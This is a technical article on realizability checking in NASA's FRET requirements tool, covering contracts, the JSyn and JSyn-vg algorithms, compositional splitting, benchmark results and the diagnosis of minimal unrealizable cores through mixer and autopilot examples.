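# Realizability checking of requirements in FRET: the work of Anastasia Mavridou, Andreas Katis and colleagues

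## What it means for requirements to be realizable

Realizability checking tests, before anyone designs a system, whether any system could meet a given set of requirements. It applies to reactive systems, which run continuously and respond to inputs outside their control, such as an autopilot reading its sensors or a medical pump responding to button presses. A set of requirements is realizable if some implementation satisfies all of them for every sequence of inputs that the stated assumptions allow. Otherwise, every possible design violates at least one requirement on some allowed sequence of inputs.

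FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, is NASA's open-source program for writing requirements in restricted English and translating them into logic. Anastasia Mavridou and Andreas Katis developed most of its realizability check with Dimitra Giannakopoulou, Thomas Pressburger, Johann Schumann and others. Mavridou and Katis worked at NASA's Ames Research Center as employees of the contractor KBR. Mavridou joined the centre's Robust Software Engineering group after a doctorate in Lausanne and a postdoc at Vanderbilt, according to the notice for Mavridou's talk *Bridging the Gap Between Requirements and Model Analysis*.

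This work began with a June 2019 NASA memorandum by David Kooi and Mavridou, which proposed splitting requirements into independent groups but left out assumptions about the environment. A year later, *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, by Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, still described realizability checking as under development. Mavridou, Katis and colleagues extended the theory to include assumptions in *From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, presented at the 2021 Formal Methods symposium. Katis, Mavridou and colleagues presented the check as a working part of the tool in *Capture, Analyze, Diagnose*, at the 2022 Computer Aided Verification conference. That paper also presented a way to trace a failure to the requirements that cause it. The repository page for NASA's *FRET*, now at version 3.0, lists Katis and Mavridou as contacts.

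### From restricted English to a solver

The running example in the 2021 paper is the controller of a liquid mixer, with twelve requirements that Mavridou and colleagues took over from an earlier study of a different tool. The first of them, LM-001, looks like this in FRETish, the restricted English of FRET (with the variable names shortened):

```
when start the mixer shall immediately satisfy
    if !level_1 then valve_0
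```

A FRETish sentence has up to six fields. "When start" is the condition. It triggers the requirement at the step where `start` turns from false to true, or at the first step if `start` is already true then. Holding the button down does not trigger it again. "The mixer" is the component, and "shall" is a fixed word. "Immediately" is the timing and means in the same time step. The response is the Boolean expression after "satisfy", where the exclamation mark means "not". It requires valve 0 to be open if the liquid has not reached level 1. The remaining field, scope, would come first, as in "in roll_hold mode". LM-001 has no scope, so it applies during the whole run. Pressburger, Katis and colleagues count eight scopes and ten timings in *Authoring, Analyzing, and Monitoring Requirements for a Lift-Plus-Cruise Aircraft*.

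FRET keeps a ready-made formula for each combination of scope, condition and timing, and fills in the variables of the particular sentence. For the realizability check it uses formulas in past-time temporal logic, which describe the present step and the steps before it. For LM-001 the formula comes to this:

```
H( (start ∧ (first ∨ Y ¬start)) ⇒ (¬level_1 ⇒ valve_0) )
```

Here H means "at every step so far", Y means "at the previous step", and `first` is true only at the first step. FRET then turns the formula into Lustre, a language of equations that a program evaluates step by step:

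```
(start and (true -> not pre start)) => (not level_1 => valve_0)
```

In Lustre, `pre` gives a variable's value one step earlier, and the arrow supplies a value for the first step, where there is no earlier one. A model checker reads the Lustre code and turns the realizability question into queries for an SMT solver. The solver is a program that decides whether any values make a logical formula with arithmetic true.

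Before realizability can be checked, the user has to declare each variable an input, which the environment sets, or an output, which the system controls. In the theory, outputs and internal variables are both called state variables. The declarations don't change the formula for LM-001, but they can change whether the requirements are realizable. If someone declared the mixer's emergency button an output by mistake, a controller that never pressed the button would count as a solution, and a conflict about emergencies would disappear from the results.

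### Consistent and realizable

LM-009, another of the twelve requirements, closes the valve that LM-001 opens:

```
when emergency the mixer shall immediately satisfy !valve_0
```

Requirements are consistent if at least one run of the system could satisfy them all. LM-001 and LM-009 meet this condition. Suppose an operator presses start at step 3, with the tank low, and emergency at step 8. If the controller opens valve 0 at step 3 and closes it at step 8, both requirements hold. But if the operator presses both buttons at the same step while the tank is low, LM-001 requires the valve to be open at that step and LM-009 requires it to be closed. The controller chooses only the valve's position and can't prevent these inputs, so it must violate one of the requirements. The pair is therefore unrealizable, even though it is consistent. Mavridou and colleagues found this conflict when they ran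 the check, as the earlier study had with its own tool.

There are two obvious repairs. One is to add an assumption, `!(start & emergency)`, which takes the double press out of the inputs that the controller has to handle. The other is to give the emergency button priority by rewriting LM-001:

```
when start the mixer shall immediately satisfy
    if (!level_1 & !emergency) then valve_0
```

Either the assumption or the priority rule makes the pair of requirements realizable. However, once an input violates an assumption, the requirements no longer restrict what the system does. If somebody does press both buttons, a controller that leaves valve 0 open still technically satisfies the specification, whereas the priority rule would still restrict what the controller does. The assumption is the better choice only where something outside the controller, such as a mechanical interlock, prevents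 the double press.

Engineers easily miss this kind of conflict. In *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories*, Gacek, Katis and colleagues (2015) describe a graduate class in which six teams of four students formalized the requirements of a microwave oven's two software components and used them to prove three safety requirements for the whole oven. Every team produced the proofs, but only one had written component requirements that anybody could implement. One team required the remaining cooking time to fall while the oven was cooking, and also to stay the same while the keypad was enabled and nobody pressed a digit. The students' tool had a consistency check, but it missed this conflict because it only looked for one environment in which the component works. The other teams' proofs were valid but assumed components that could not exist, and that experience persuaded the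 researchers to build a realizability check.

### Contracts, viable states and a game

Mavridou and colleagues make "whatever the environment does" exact by writing the requirements as an assume-guarantee contract, which pairs assumptions about the environment with guarantees that the system must keep while the assumptions hold. Let s be the current state, a the inputs, and s′ the next state. The assumption A(s, a) is true if the environment may send inputs a in state s. The guarantee has two parts. G_I(s) is true if s is a permitted initial state, and G_T(s, a, s′) is true if the system may move from s to s′ on receiving a. The mixer has no assumptions and no initial guarantees, so A and G_I are always true, and G_T is the conjunction of the twelve requirements.

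Two definitions then carry the whole theory:

```
Viable(s)  =  ∀a. ( A(s,a) ⇒ ∃s′. G_T(s,a,s′) ∧ Viable(s′) )

Realizable =  ∃s. G_I(s) ∧ Viable(s)
```

A state is viable if, for every allowed input, there is a permitted next state that is also viable. A contract is realizable if some permitted initial state is viable. The definition of viability is circular, so several sets of states may satisfy it, usually including the empty set. Mavridou and colleagues therefore use the largest such set, called the greatest fixed point. It contains every state from which the system can keep responding to allowed inputs forever.

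When unrolled, the first formula means that for every first input there is a first response such that for every second input there is a second response, and so on without end. This is a game in which the environment moves first in each round. The system loses if it ever lacks a permitted response, and otherwise it wins. *Validity-Guided Synthesis of Reactive Systems from Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Katis, Fedyukovich and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a game in which Cinderella guards five buckets that hold two units of water each. In each round, her stepmother divides one unit of water among the buckets as she likes, and Cinderella may then empty two neighbouring buckets. Cinderella can always prevent an overflow, so the contract is realizable, but it would be unrealizable without the assumption that limits the stepmother to one unit per round.

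The mixer shows why the definition must cover more than one step. Because "when" is triggered by a button going down, the state must record whether each button was down at the previous step. If both buttons were up, the environment can press both while the tank is low, and the controller immediately has no way to meet the requirements. If start was already down, pressing both is harmless because start is not newly pressed, so a one-step check would pass this state. But the environment can release both buttons and then press them together. So no state of the mixer is viable, and no choice of initial state makes the requirements realizable.

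Gacek and colleagues proved that a system meeting the contract exists exactly when there is a viable initial state. If a system meets the contract, every state it can reach under allowed inputs is viable, including its initial state. Conversely, given a viable initial state, one can build a system that starts there and always moves to a permitted state that is again viable. In *Machine-Checked Proofs For Realizability Checking Algorithms*, Katis, Gacek and Whalen (2015) redid the proofs in Coq, a program that verifies each step of a proof. They found missing assumptions and an error in their own definition of realizability, but these problems did not affect the algorithm in the tool.

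### How solvers decide the question

FRET's 2021 version used two algorithms in the JKind model checker. The older one, JSyn, comes from the 2015 paper by Gacek and colleagues and resembles a proof by induction on the number of steps n. Its base check tests whether the system can start in a permitted state and respond to any allowed inputs for n steps. Its extend check tests whether every permitted path of n steps, starting from any state, can continue for one more step on any allowed input. If the base check fails for some n, the contract is unrealizable. If both checks succeed, it is realizable. If only the extend check fails, the algorithm tries the next n.

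In this exact form both verdicts are reliable, but the base check is impractical because it alternates between "for every input" and "there is a response" once per round, and solvers perform poorly on such deep nesting. Gacek and colleagues replaced it with a condition that is simpler but stricter than necessary: every permitted path of n steps from a permitted initial state can continue. The simplified check fails if any permitted path leads to a dead end, even if a controller could avoid that path. In their counterexample, the state is an integer, and the system can move from any state except 0 to any state, but has no move from 0. A controller that starts at 1 and stays there satisfies the contract forever, yet the algorithm reports "unrealizable" because the simplified check finds a path into 0. JSyn's "unrealizable" verdicts can therefore be wrong, although its "realizable" verdicts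 are reliable.

In 2015 the group thought such false alarms were unlikely and had not encountered any, but the results that Mavridou and colleagues published in 2021 include one. It occurred with the Triplex Signal Monitor, a redundancy manager with six requirements from a set of Lockheed Martin test problems. JSyn returned "unrealizable" after 3.33 seconds. The second algorithm, JSyn-vg, whose "realizable" and "unrealizable" verdicts are both sound, returned "realizable" after 242.67 seconds.

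JSyn-vg, from the 2017 paper by Katis and colleagues, computes the greatest fixed point itself. It starts with a candidate set F that contains every state. In each round, a solver checks whether the system can respond to every allowed input from every state in F and stay in F. If it cannot, the solver returns the combinations of state and input for which such a response exists. The algorithm cannot keep only these combinations, because that would rule out other allowed inputs, and the environment chooses the inputs. Instead, it uses a second query to find the states where at least one allowed input has no such response, and removes them from F.

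On LM-001 and LM-009, the first round removes the states in which both buttons were up. The second removes all the others, because releasing both buttons leads to a state already removed. F is now empty, so the test succeeds trivially. No initial state remains, so the verdict is "unrealizable". The algorithm is sound because it never removes a viable state, and when the test succeeds, execution can continue forever from every state left in F, so F contains exactly the viable states.

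JSyn-vg can take much longer than JSyn. On one flight control contract with nine requirements, JSyn established realizability in 53.31 seconds, while JSyn-vg had not finished after twelve hours. But JSyn-vg is sometimes faster. On a set of ten requirements for control-loop regulators, it proved realizability in 99.52 seconds and JSyn produced no result. Mavridou and colleagues suggest using JSyn for quick positive answers and JSyn-vg for trustworthy negative ones, preferably after splitting the contract into smaller parts. The underlying solver also caused some of the slowness. When the team switched to the Z3 solver for the hardest step, the time for one autopilot example with thirteen requirements fell from 1,524.82 seconds to 0.6 seconds.

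FRET's other engine is Kind 2, a model checker from the University of Iowa, which gained a realizability check in 2022. Larraz and Tinelli (2022) introduced the check in *Realizability Checking of Contracts with Kind 2* as a way to catch flawed component specifications. According to *Beyond model checking of idealized Lustre in Kind 2* (Larraz, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2022), the procedure largely follows JSyn-vg but can use general-purpose solvers such as Z3 and cvc5 instead of a dedicated one. For an unrealizable contract, Kind 2 can print a trace that ends where the system has no permitted next move. It also has an option, described in its *Contract Check* manual page, to test whether an unrealizable contract is satisfiable for at least one allowed input sequence. This amounts to the consistency test again, and it distinguishes requirements that conflict only under certain inputs from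 requirements that no run could satisfy.

### Unknown answers and "eventually"

If all variables are true-or-false, there are finitely many states, and JSyn-vg must stop because each round removes at least one state. Even then, the general problem has doubly exponential complexity, as Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989. FRET also allows integers and real numbers of any size, which make the problem undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case.

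A countdown, which Gacek and colleagues use as an example, shows what goes wrong. The state is an integer, the system may start at any number from 0 upwards, and at each step it must go down by exactly one without passing below 0. This is plainly unrealizable, since every start runs out. But a system that starts at n survives n rounds, so JSyn's exact base check succeeds for every n and the algorithm never stops. JSyn-vg does no better here. Its first round leaves the numbers from 1 upwards, its second those from 2 upwards, and it goes on like this without ever reaching the empty set. (The simplified JSyn answers "unrealizable" immediately, and happens to be right.)

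A realizability checker must therefore be able to return "unknown", which is not evidence that the requirements are realizable or that they are unrealizable. This can happen because the checker runs out of time or because the requirements multiply variables together, which SMT solvers only partly support. On the Effector Blender, a Lockheed Martin problem about allocating control among an aircraft's effectors, both algorithms returned "unknown" for five requirements in under two seconds.

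JSyn and JSyn-vg are also limited to safety properties, whose violation can be seen at a definite step, such as when a valve is open but should be closed. They do not cover liveness properties, which require something to happen eventually but set no deadline. Katis and colleagues suggested in 2017 that JSyn-vg could be extended to liveness properties that reduce to safety properties, but a 2022 tool comparison by Katis and colleagues still lists liveness as unsupported in FRET.

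This matters because "eventually" is FRETish's default timing. Someone who writes "when start the mixer shall satisfy valve_0" without specifying a timing has required only that the valve open at some later step. No finite run can violate that requirement, because the valve could still open later, so a "realizable" result from a safety check does not guarantee that a controller can satisfy it together with the other requirements. If the requirement applies only within a scope that ends, a missing response becomes a violation when the scope ends. Otherwise, the requirement needs a deadline. Pressburger and colleagues, for example, required an aircraft to reach hovering flight "within 10 ticks", which gives the solver a definite step at which the requirement can fail.

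## Splitting the check into independent parts

A monolithic check puts all the requirements into one query. The flight control contract that JSyn-vg could not finish in twelve hours had only nine requirements, but its query had 1,481 variables. Many requirements have little to do with each other. In the mixer, for example, no requirement on the stirring motor restricts valve 0. Mavridou and colleagues therefore worked out when a solver can check groups of requirements separately and still reach the correct verdict for the whole set.

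They call the contract for each group a partial contract, which is an assume-guarantee contract that refers to only some of the state variables. Let SV be the set of all state variables and SVᵢ the subset that part i refers to. The assumption Aᵢ and the guarantee Gᵢ may depend only on the inputs and the variables in SVᵢ. Several parts may read the same input, but the theory does not cover parts that communicate, where one part's output is another part's input.

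### Two ways that splitting can mislead

If two parts share a state variable, the split check can report requirements as realizable when they are not. Suppose LM-001 and LM-009 went into separate parts. A controller that always keeps valve 0 open satisfies LM-001, and one that always keeps it closed satisfies LM-009, so both parts pass. But no single controller can satisfy both requirements, because of the double button press. Mavridou and colleagues call this guarantee interference.

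Differences between the parts' assumptions can make the split check report a realizable contract as unrealizable. Mavridou, Katis and colleagues call this assumption interference. In their example, an input i appears in two assumptions, A₁ (i > 0) and A₂ (i < 3). The original contract has both assumptions, so it does not restrict the system when i = 5. The first part has only A₁, which 5 satisfies, so it must handle that input. Suppose its guarantee requires an output o with i ≤ o ≤ 4. No such output exists for i = 5, so the first part is unrealizable. The original contract may still be realizable, because it only has to handle inputs with 0 < i < 3, and o = 4 satisfies the guarantee for all of them.

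### When the parts decide the whole

To rule out both errors, Mavridou and colleagues first define what it means for one system to satisfy a set of partial contracts. They adapt the definition of a viable state:

```
PViable(s) = ∀a. ( (A₁ ∨ … ∨ Aₙ) ⇒
                   ∃s′. (A₁ ⇒ G_T1) ∧ … ∧ (Aₙ ⇒ G_Tn) ∧ PViable(s′) )
```

Each Aᵢ and each G_Tᵢ depends only on its own part's variables. At every step, the system must satisfy the guarantee of each part whose assumption holds. It may do anything only if all the assumptions fail. The set of contracts is realizable, written PRealizable, if some state satisfies every initial guarantee and is viable in this sense.

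Theorem 1 applies if the sets SVᵢ have no variable in common and together contain every state variable:

```
PRealizable  ⇔  Realizable(A₁,G₁) ∧ … ∧ Realizable(Aₙ,Gₙ)
```

One system can satisfy all the partial contracts exactly when each is realizable on its own. Without shared state variables, the parts' implementations can run side by side, because none sets a variable that another needs.

Theorem 1 does not yet settle the original contract, which restricts the system only when all the assumptions hold. The definition of PViable restricts it as soon as one of them holds. These conditions coincide only if the assumptions are all equivalent. Equivalent assumptions, in turn, cannot depend on the state. If A₁ changed with the position of valve 0, A₂ would have to change with it, but valve 0 is not among the variables that A₂ can refer to. So Theorem 2 requires one assumption A, the same for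 every part and independent of state, in addition to the condition on shared variables:

```
Realizable(A,G)  ⇔  Realizable(A,G₁) ∧ … ∧ Realizable(A,Gₙ)
```

The original contract is then realizable exactly when every part is. The common assumption matters most when a part is unrealizable. If some sequence of inputs forces every implementation of one part to violate the contract, it does the same to every implementation of the whole, because the other parts don't affect that part's variables. This holds only if the original contract allows those inputs.

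Requiring assumptions to be independent of state excludes some natural ones. For example, an engineer might want to assume that the mixer's 60-second timer never expires before the controller starts it. This assumption depends on whether the controller has started the timer, which is part of the state, so Theorem 2 does not cover a contract that includes it.

If the parts share no state variables and each is realizable under its own assumption, the original contract is realizable too. This holds even when the assumptions differ, because the parts' implementations handle at least all the inputs that the original contract allows. An unrealizable part does not imply that the original contract is unrealizable, as the example with i = 5 shows. For the timer, an engineer could drop the assumption and check each part against all inputs. If every part passes, the mixer's requirements are also realizable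 with the assumption, but if one fails, they may or may not be.

### The mixer in six parts

FRET finds the parts with a requirements graph, in which each requirement is a node and an edge joins any two requirements that share a state variable. Each part is a connected component of this graph, meaning a requirement together with every requirement that can be reached from it along edges. This use of "component" is unrelated to the component named in a FRETish sentence, such as the mixer. A standard graph algorithm finds the connected components in time proportional to the number of nodes and edges, without calling a solver. Each part keeps the contract's full assumption, so Theorem 2 applies whenever that assumption is independent of state.

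Shared inputs create no edges. LM-009 to LM-012 all respond to the emergency button, but each of them controls a different output. Nor does it matter that several requirements depend on whether the button was down one step earlier. The system has no choice about that value, and each part can keep its own copy. The twelve requirements form six connected components, one for each state variable:

| State variable | Requirements | Verdict |
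|---|---|---|
| Valve 0 | LM-001, LM-002, LM-009 | unrealizable |
| Valve 1 | LM-003, LM-004, LM-010 | realizable |
| Valve 2 | LM-008, LM-011 | realizable |
| Stirring motor | LM-006, LM-012 | realizable |
| 60-second timer start | LM-005 | realizable |
| 120-second timer start | LM-007 | realizable |

The emergency button closes valves 1 and 2 and stops the motor just as it closes valve 0, yet only the valve 0 component fails. The difference lies in how the other requirements end. LM-003, which opens valve 1, reads as follows with shortened names:

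```
when level_1 the mixer shall until emergency satisfy
    if !level_2 then valve_1
```

The obligation to keep valve 1 open ends at the step where someone presses the emergency button, which is also the step where LM-010 closes the valve. LM-008 and LM-006 contain the same exception for valve 2 and the motor, but LM-001 has no such exception. LM-002 does not conflict with LM-001, because it closes valve 0 when the liquid reaches level 1, and LM-001 opens the valve only below that level. Splitting thus narrows the search for the conflict from twelve requirements to three before any further diagnosis.

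### What splitting gained on twelve benchmarks

Mavridou and colleagues compared monolithic and compositional checks on twelve benchmarks, with a limit of twelve hours and a virtual machine that had four cores and 4.5 GB of memory. The benchmarks contain ten distinct sets of requirements, two of which appear in two versions. Besides the mixer, they come from a research project on infusion pumps, NASA's Quad-Redundant Flight Control System and the Lockheed Martin problems. The team left out Lockheed Martin problems on which the work gave no new information, so the selection may flatter the method. These are the results with JSyn-vg for the mixer and the benchmarks where splitting made the most difference:

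| Benchmark | Requirements | Connected components | Monolithic time | Total compositional time | Verdict after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid mixer | 12 | 6 | 10.27 s | 5.85 s | unrealizable |
| Autopilot state machine (FSM) | 13 | 3 | 1,524.82 s | 6.74 s | unrealizable |
| Control-loop regulators (REG) | 10 | 5 | 99.52 s | 5.72 s | realizable |
| Flight control computer (FCC) | 9 | 7 | over 12 h | over 12 h for one component, 6.38 s for the rest | unknown |
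| FCC with shorter requirements | 79 | 38 | over 12 h | 16.41 s | realizable |
| Output signal selection (OSAS) | 10 | 2 | over 12 h | over 12 h for one component, 1.12 s for the other | unrealizable |
| OSAS with shorter requirements | 190 | 21 | over 12 h | 640.89 s | unrealizable |
| Beaver aircraft autopilot (AP) | 13 | 3 | over 12 h | over 12 h for one component, 8.68 s for the rest | unknown |

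FCC shows that how well the check splits depends on how people write requirements. Six of its seven components consisted of a single requirement, and JSyn-vg solved all six quickly. It timed out on the seventh, which had three requirements. The project's engineers had written long requirements "out of convenience", joining many applications of a template with "and". One of them, for example, limits a list of actuator outputs to the range from 0 to 50. Each output could have had its own requirement, but because they share one, they all belong to the same node of the graph, which also connects all the other requirements that mention any of them.

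The team split the nine requirements at their conjunctions into 79 shorter ones, which does not change their meaning. These formed 38 connected components, with about 30 variables per query, and JSyn-vg proved all the components realizable in 16.41 seconds. It still timed out on a monolithic check of the 79 requirements, so shortening the requirements was not enough without also checking the components separately. The team took FCC and OSAS directly from existing Lustre code, and in their experience people who write in FRETish seldom produce such long requirements.

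OSAS, which selects output signals in the same flight control system, contained a simpler mistake. One of its ten guarantees mentioned no state variable. A system cannot control its inputs, so it cannot guarantee anything about them, and the requirement may have been an assumption listed as a guarantee by mistake. This guarantee has no edges in the graph, so it forms a component by itself. JSyn-vg found it unrealizable in 1.12 seconds. By Theorem 2, the whole contract is therefore unrealizable, even though the check of the other component ran past twelve hours.

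JSyn-vg proved two of AP's three components realizable but timed out on the third, which contained non-linear arithmetic, so the whole contract remained undecided. The engineers at least know which requirements the solver could not handle. The Effector Blender split into two components, but its result was still "unknown".

Splitting usually made JSyn slower. Its time rose from 0.42 to 3.51 seconds on FSM, and from 1.11 to 13.10 seconds, or about a third of a second per component, on the 79 short FCC requirements. JSyn became faster only on the original FCC, where its time fell from 53.31 to 4.12 seconds. Since JSyn was already quick on most of these benchmarks, the main benefit of splitting is that JSyn-vg, the algorithm whose negative verdicts can be trusted, becomes usable on more of them.

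How much time splitting saves is uncertain, however. The most impressive gain, on FSM, depended heavily on the solver that JSyn-vg then used to eliminate quantifiers, and the team's later switch to Z3 cut the time further than splitting had. The other JSyn-vg times in the table also come from the older solver, so they don't reliably show how much time splitting saves today. Splitting has two other advantages that don't depend on the solver. A failure can be traced to a smaller group of requirements, and a timeout on one component doesn't affect the results for the rest.

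### Assumptions, modes and shared variables

Finkbeiner, Geier and Passing (2021) independently developed a similar method in *Specification Decomposition for Reactive Synthesis*. Reactive synthesis constructs a controller from a specification, while realizability checking only decides whether one exists. Their algorithm rewrites a temporal formula as a conjunction with as many parts as possible, then groups the parts that share outputs. FRET instead keeps each requirement intact so that users see their own sentences in the results. Mavridou and colleagues suggest that Finkbeiner et al.'s algorithm might split FRET's components further.

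They compared the two methods on ten specifications from the 2020 reactive synthesis competition, all ones where the other method had done well. They could compare the splits but not the verdicts, because JSyn and JSyn-vg do not support liveness properties. On nine of the ten, the two methods produced identical splits, with between two and twelve parts. On the tenth, `zoo10`, FRET's method found one part and the other method found two.

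Mavridou and colleagues attribute the difference to an optimization that gives the two parts different assumptions. Finkbeiner and colleagues drop an assumption from a part if it shares no variables with that part's guarantees or with the assumptions that remain there. They first check that the controller cannot make the assumptions false. If it could, it might satisfy the whole specification by breaking an assumption, which it could no longer do in a part where that assumption had been dropped. Under these conditions, both positive and negative verdicts carry over to the whole specification, even though the parts have different assumptions. The rule would not separate i > 0 from i < 3, because both mention i. Mavridou and colleagues left open whether the optimization fits their theory, and in the longer version of their paper Finkbeiner and colleagues judge that FRET's approach could not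 easily incorporate it.

Many specifications do not split under either method. Of 346 competition benchmarks, 207 have more than one output, which splitting requires, but the formula-level algorithm of Finkbeiner and colleagues split only 39. A slower, exact algorithm proved that 90 of the 207 cannot be split into parts with separate outputs.

In FRET's evaluation, three of the ten sets of requirements could not be split: the infusion pump, a neural network predictor and the Triplex Signal Monitor. For the monitor, splitting therefore could not shorten the four minutes JSyn-vg took to correct JSyn's false alarm. The splits failed partly because requirements shared mode variables. The infusion pump has eight modes, each with its own Boolean variable, and one requirement is that the pump always be in at least one of them. That requirement contains all eight variables and so connects every requirement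 that refers to any mode.

Mavridou and colleagues proposed studying the switching between modes separately from the behaviour within each mode. *Mode-based Reactive Synthesis* (Brizzio, Gorostiaga and colleagues, 2025) develops such a method. It divides the run into modes, exactly one of which is active at each step, rather than dividing the variables among parts that run at the same time. The user supplies the modes and, optionally, the permitted transitions. The method then simplifies the specification for each mode, for instance by removing a requirement that applies only in hover mode from the specification for forward flight. Two modes can control the same output because they are never active at the same step.

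Transitions between modes are the difficult part. For example, a requirement in one mode might demand a switch to another mode at the next step and a certain output at the step after that. The system leaves the first mode before the output is due, so the obligation carries over to the second mode. The method lists the obligations that might carry over to each mode and initially treats every combination of them as a possible starting condition. It then removes the combinations from which a mode's specification is unrealizable, and repeats this until it finds no more to remove. For a counter that runs from 1 to 20, with one mode for 1 to 10 and another for 11 to 20, it computed starting conditions of 1 and 11.

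Brizzio and colleagues tested the mode-based method on thirteen specifications, each in a realizable and an unrealizable version, and compared it with Strix, a leading synthesis tool, under a ten-minute limit. They report that the earlier methods, which divide the variables, failed on all of these specifications. Strix solved four of the realizable versions and four of the unrealizable ones. The mode-based method solved all 26, each within 194 seconds. On `fret-lift`, a specification with four modes, it needed about 27 seconds for the realizable version and 80 for the unrealizable one, while Strix timed out on both. Strix was faster on the unrealizable version of a smaller thermostat example, taking 74 seconds when the mode-based method took at least 100.

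The method's "realizable" verdicts are sound, but it can wrongly report a specification as unrealizable because it makes the system choose its next mode before reading the next input. Suppose a requirement allows the system to stay in its mode when an input e is true and forces it to switch when e is false. A controller that reads e first can comply, yet the method finds no solution. Brizzio and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the current values of the variables always determine the next mode, and they adapted all their test specifications to meet that condition. The method also restricts assumptions to conditions on a single step, partly to avoid the false negatives that Mavridou and colleagues had described. It does not yet handle the unbounded integers and real numbers that FRET allows, so it cannot simply replace FRET's own way of splitting contracts.

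## Finding which requirements conflict

The verdict "unrealizable" does not identify which requirements conflict. Engineers cannot find the conflict by running the system, as they would with a program that fails a test, because an unrealizable set of requirements has no implementation. Reading the requirements one at a time seldom helps, because each is usually realizable by itself. Splitting the set into connected components narrows the search, but a component can still contain many requirements, and some sets, such as the infusion pump's, do not split. Katis and colleagues therefore added a diagnosis step to FRET in 2022. It lists the groups of requirements that conflict, leaving out any requirement not needed for the conflict, and produces an example run for each group.

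### Minimal unrealizable cores

Each of these groups is a minimal unrealizable core. A set of requirements C is such a core if two conditions hold:

```
C is unrealizable
C without r is realizable, for every requirement r in C
```

In the mixer's valve 0 component, LM-001 and LM-009 form a minimal core, because they are unrealizable together but a controller can meet either one alone. The component's only other requirement is LM-002, so all three together are also unrealizable but are not a minimal core.

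Removing one requirement at a time, as the definition does, is enough to rule out a smaller conflict within C, because adding a requirement to an unrealizable set can never make it realizable. If C contained a smaller conflict, at least one of the sets "C without r" would contain it too and would also be unrealizable.

The assumptions stay fixed throughout, for a reason that Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem explain in *Debugging Formal Specifications*, the work on which FRET's diagnosis builds. Replacing any assumption with one that is always false makes the whole specification realizable, because the system no longer has to guarantee anything. A search that could also change assumptions would therefore flag every one of them as a possible error.

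A set can have several minimal cores, and they can overlap. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) has an example with three requirements for an arbiter, which answers requests with grants:

```
φ1: every request r1 eventually gets a grant g1
φ2: every request r2 eventually gets a grant g2
φ3: there are no grants while a is false
```

If the environment makes both requests and keeps `a` false forever, φ1 conflicts with φ3, and so does φ2. The minimal cores are {φ1, φ3} and {φ2, φ3}. An engineer who has seen only the first core might rewrite φ1, run the check again and get the same result, because φ2 still conflicts with φ3.

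A repair has to change at least one requirement in every core. For the arbiter, that means either φ3 or both φ1 and φ2. Könighofer and colleagues prove that the smallest sets of requirements that can be weakened to make a specification realizable are exactly the smallest sets that include a requirement from every core. In their bus arbiter example, one core had seven guarantees, but only two of them could make the specification realizable when weakened alone. Dropping one of the others resolved that core but left a similar conflict over the other client's grant signal.

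Weakening a requirement cannot create a new conflict, but other changes to it can. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), a study of requirements for a robot that helps people dress, gives this as a reason to repeat the check after each change. The researchers did so after their first check revealed conflicting requirements.

### Searching for every core

FRET takes a connected component that has failed the check and shrinks it by delta debugging, a method that programmers first used to find which part of an input makes a program fail. It works as follows:

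1. Divide the set into two parts and check each. If one is unrealizable, continue with that part alone.
2. Otherwise, leave out each part in turn and check the rest. If the rest is unrealizable, continue with that.
3. If neither step shrinks the set, divide it into twice as many parts, or into single requirements if there are too few, and try again.
4. Stop when the parts are single requirements and leaving out any of them makes the set realizable.

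For valve 0, the two parts might be {LM-001, LM-002} and {LM-009}. Both are realizable, so the algorithm divides the set into its three individual requirements, which are also realizable. Removing LM-001 from the full set leaves a realizable set. Removing LM-002 instead leaves LM-001 and LM-009, which are unrealizable together, and removing either of those makes the set realizable.

The number of checks delta debugging needs grows with the logarithm of the number of requirements in the best case, and with the square of that number in the worst case. A simpler method tries removing each requirement in turn, and always needs one check per requirement. On the benchmarks of Könighofer and colleagues, delta debugging was 157 times faster in total, though it was slower on one family of specifications. These benchmarks were hardware specifications with only Boolean signals and artificial errors,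 so the speedup may be quite different for FRET's numerical requirements.

To find further cores, the search removes one requirement in a known core from the full set and checks what is left. If the remaining set is still unrealizable, it must contain another core, and delta debugging can find it. For the arbiter, suppose the search finds {φ1, φ3} first. The set is still unrealizable without φ1, and delta debugging finds {φ2, φ3} in it. The set is realizable without φ3, so every core contains φ3. Könighofer and colleagues used a search of this kind to list possible repairs, and Katis and colleagues adapted it to return all the minimal cores.

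Maoz and Shalom (2021) point out in *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* that the number of cores can grow exponentially with the number of requirements. Splitting the contract into connected components beforehand also helps here. Under the conditions of Theorem 2, no minimal core can span two components, because the requirements from one of them would already be unrealizable by themselves.

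The diagnosis is reliable only if the realizability checks are correct. If JSyn wrongly reported a subset as unrealizable, delta debugging would continue with that subset and might discard a requirement that is part of the real conflict. Some controller could then satisfy all the requirements in the reported core.

### Two autopilot requirements, tick by tick

In the autopilot state machine FSM, two of the three connected components are unrealizable, and the first of these has four minimal cores. Cores from different components have no requirement in common, so no change to a single requirement can repair FSM. One of the four cores consists of these two requirements, given here in plain English:

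- **FSM-006:** If the pilot is in control (`standby`) and the sensor data is good, the autopilot must go from MANEUVER to STANDBY and remain there for the next 5 ticks.
- **FSM-007:** If the system is supported and the sensor data is good, the autopilot must go from MANEUVER to TRANSITION within the next 5 ticks.

The inputs are `standby`, `supported` and `good`, and the output is STATE. Katis and colleagues describe a failure in which the autopilot obeys FSM-006 for five ticks and thereby misses the deadline in FSM-007. With the autopilot initially in MANEUVER, such a run looks like this:

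| Tick | Inputs that are true | STATE | Effect of the requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `good` | MANEUVER | Neither requirement applies yet |
| 1 | `standby`, `supported`, `good` | STANDBY | FSM-006 requires STANDBY up to tick 6; FSM-007 requires TRANSITION by tick 6 |
| 2–5 | `good` | STANDBY | FSM-006 rules out TRANSITION |
| 6 | `good` | no permitted value | FSM-006 still requires STANDBY, and FSM-007 now requires TRANSITION |

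The run ends at tick 6, but the inputs at tick 1 determined the outcome, because FSM-006 fixed the autopilot's behavior from then on. If `supported` had become true one tick before `standby`, the autopilot could have moved to TRANSITION immediately and met both requirements. An engineer could therefore resolve the conflict by giving the pilot priority, for example by making FSM-007 apply only when `standby` is false.

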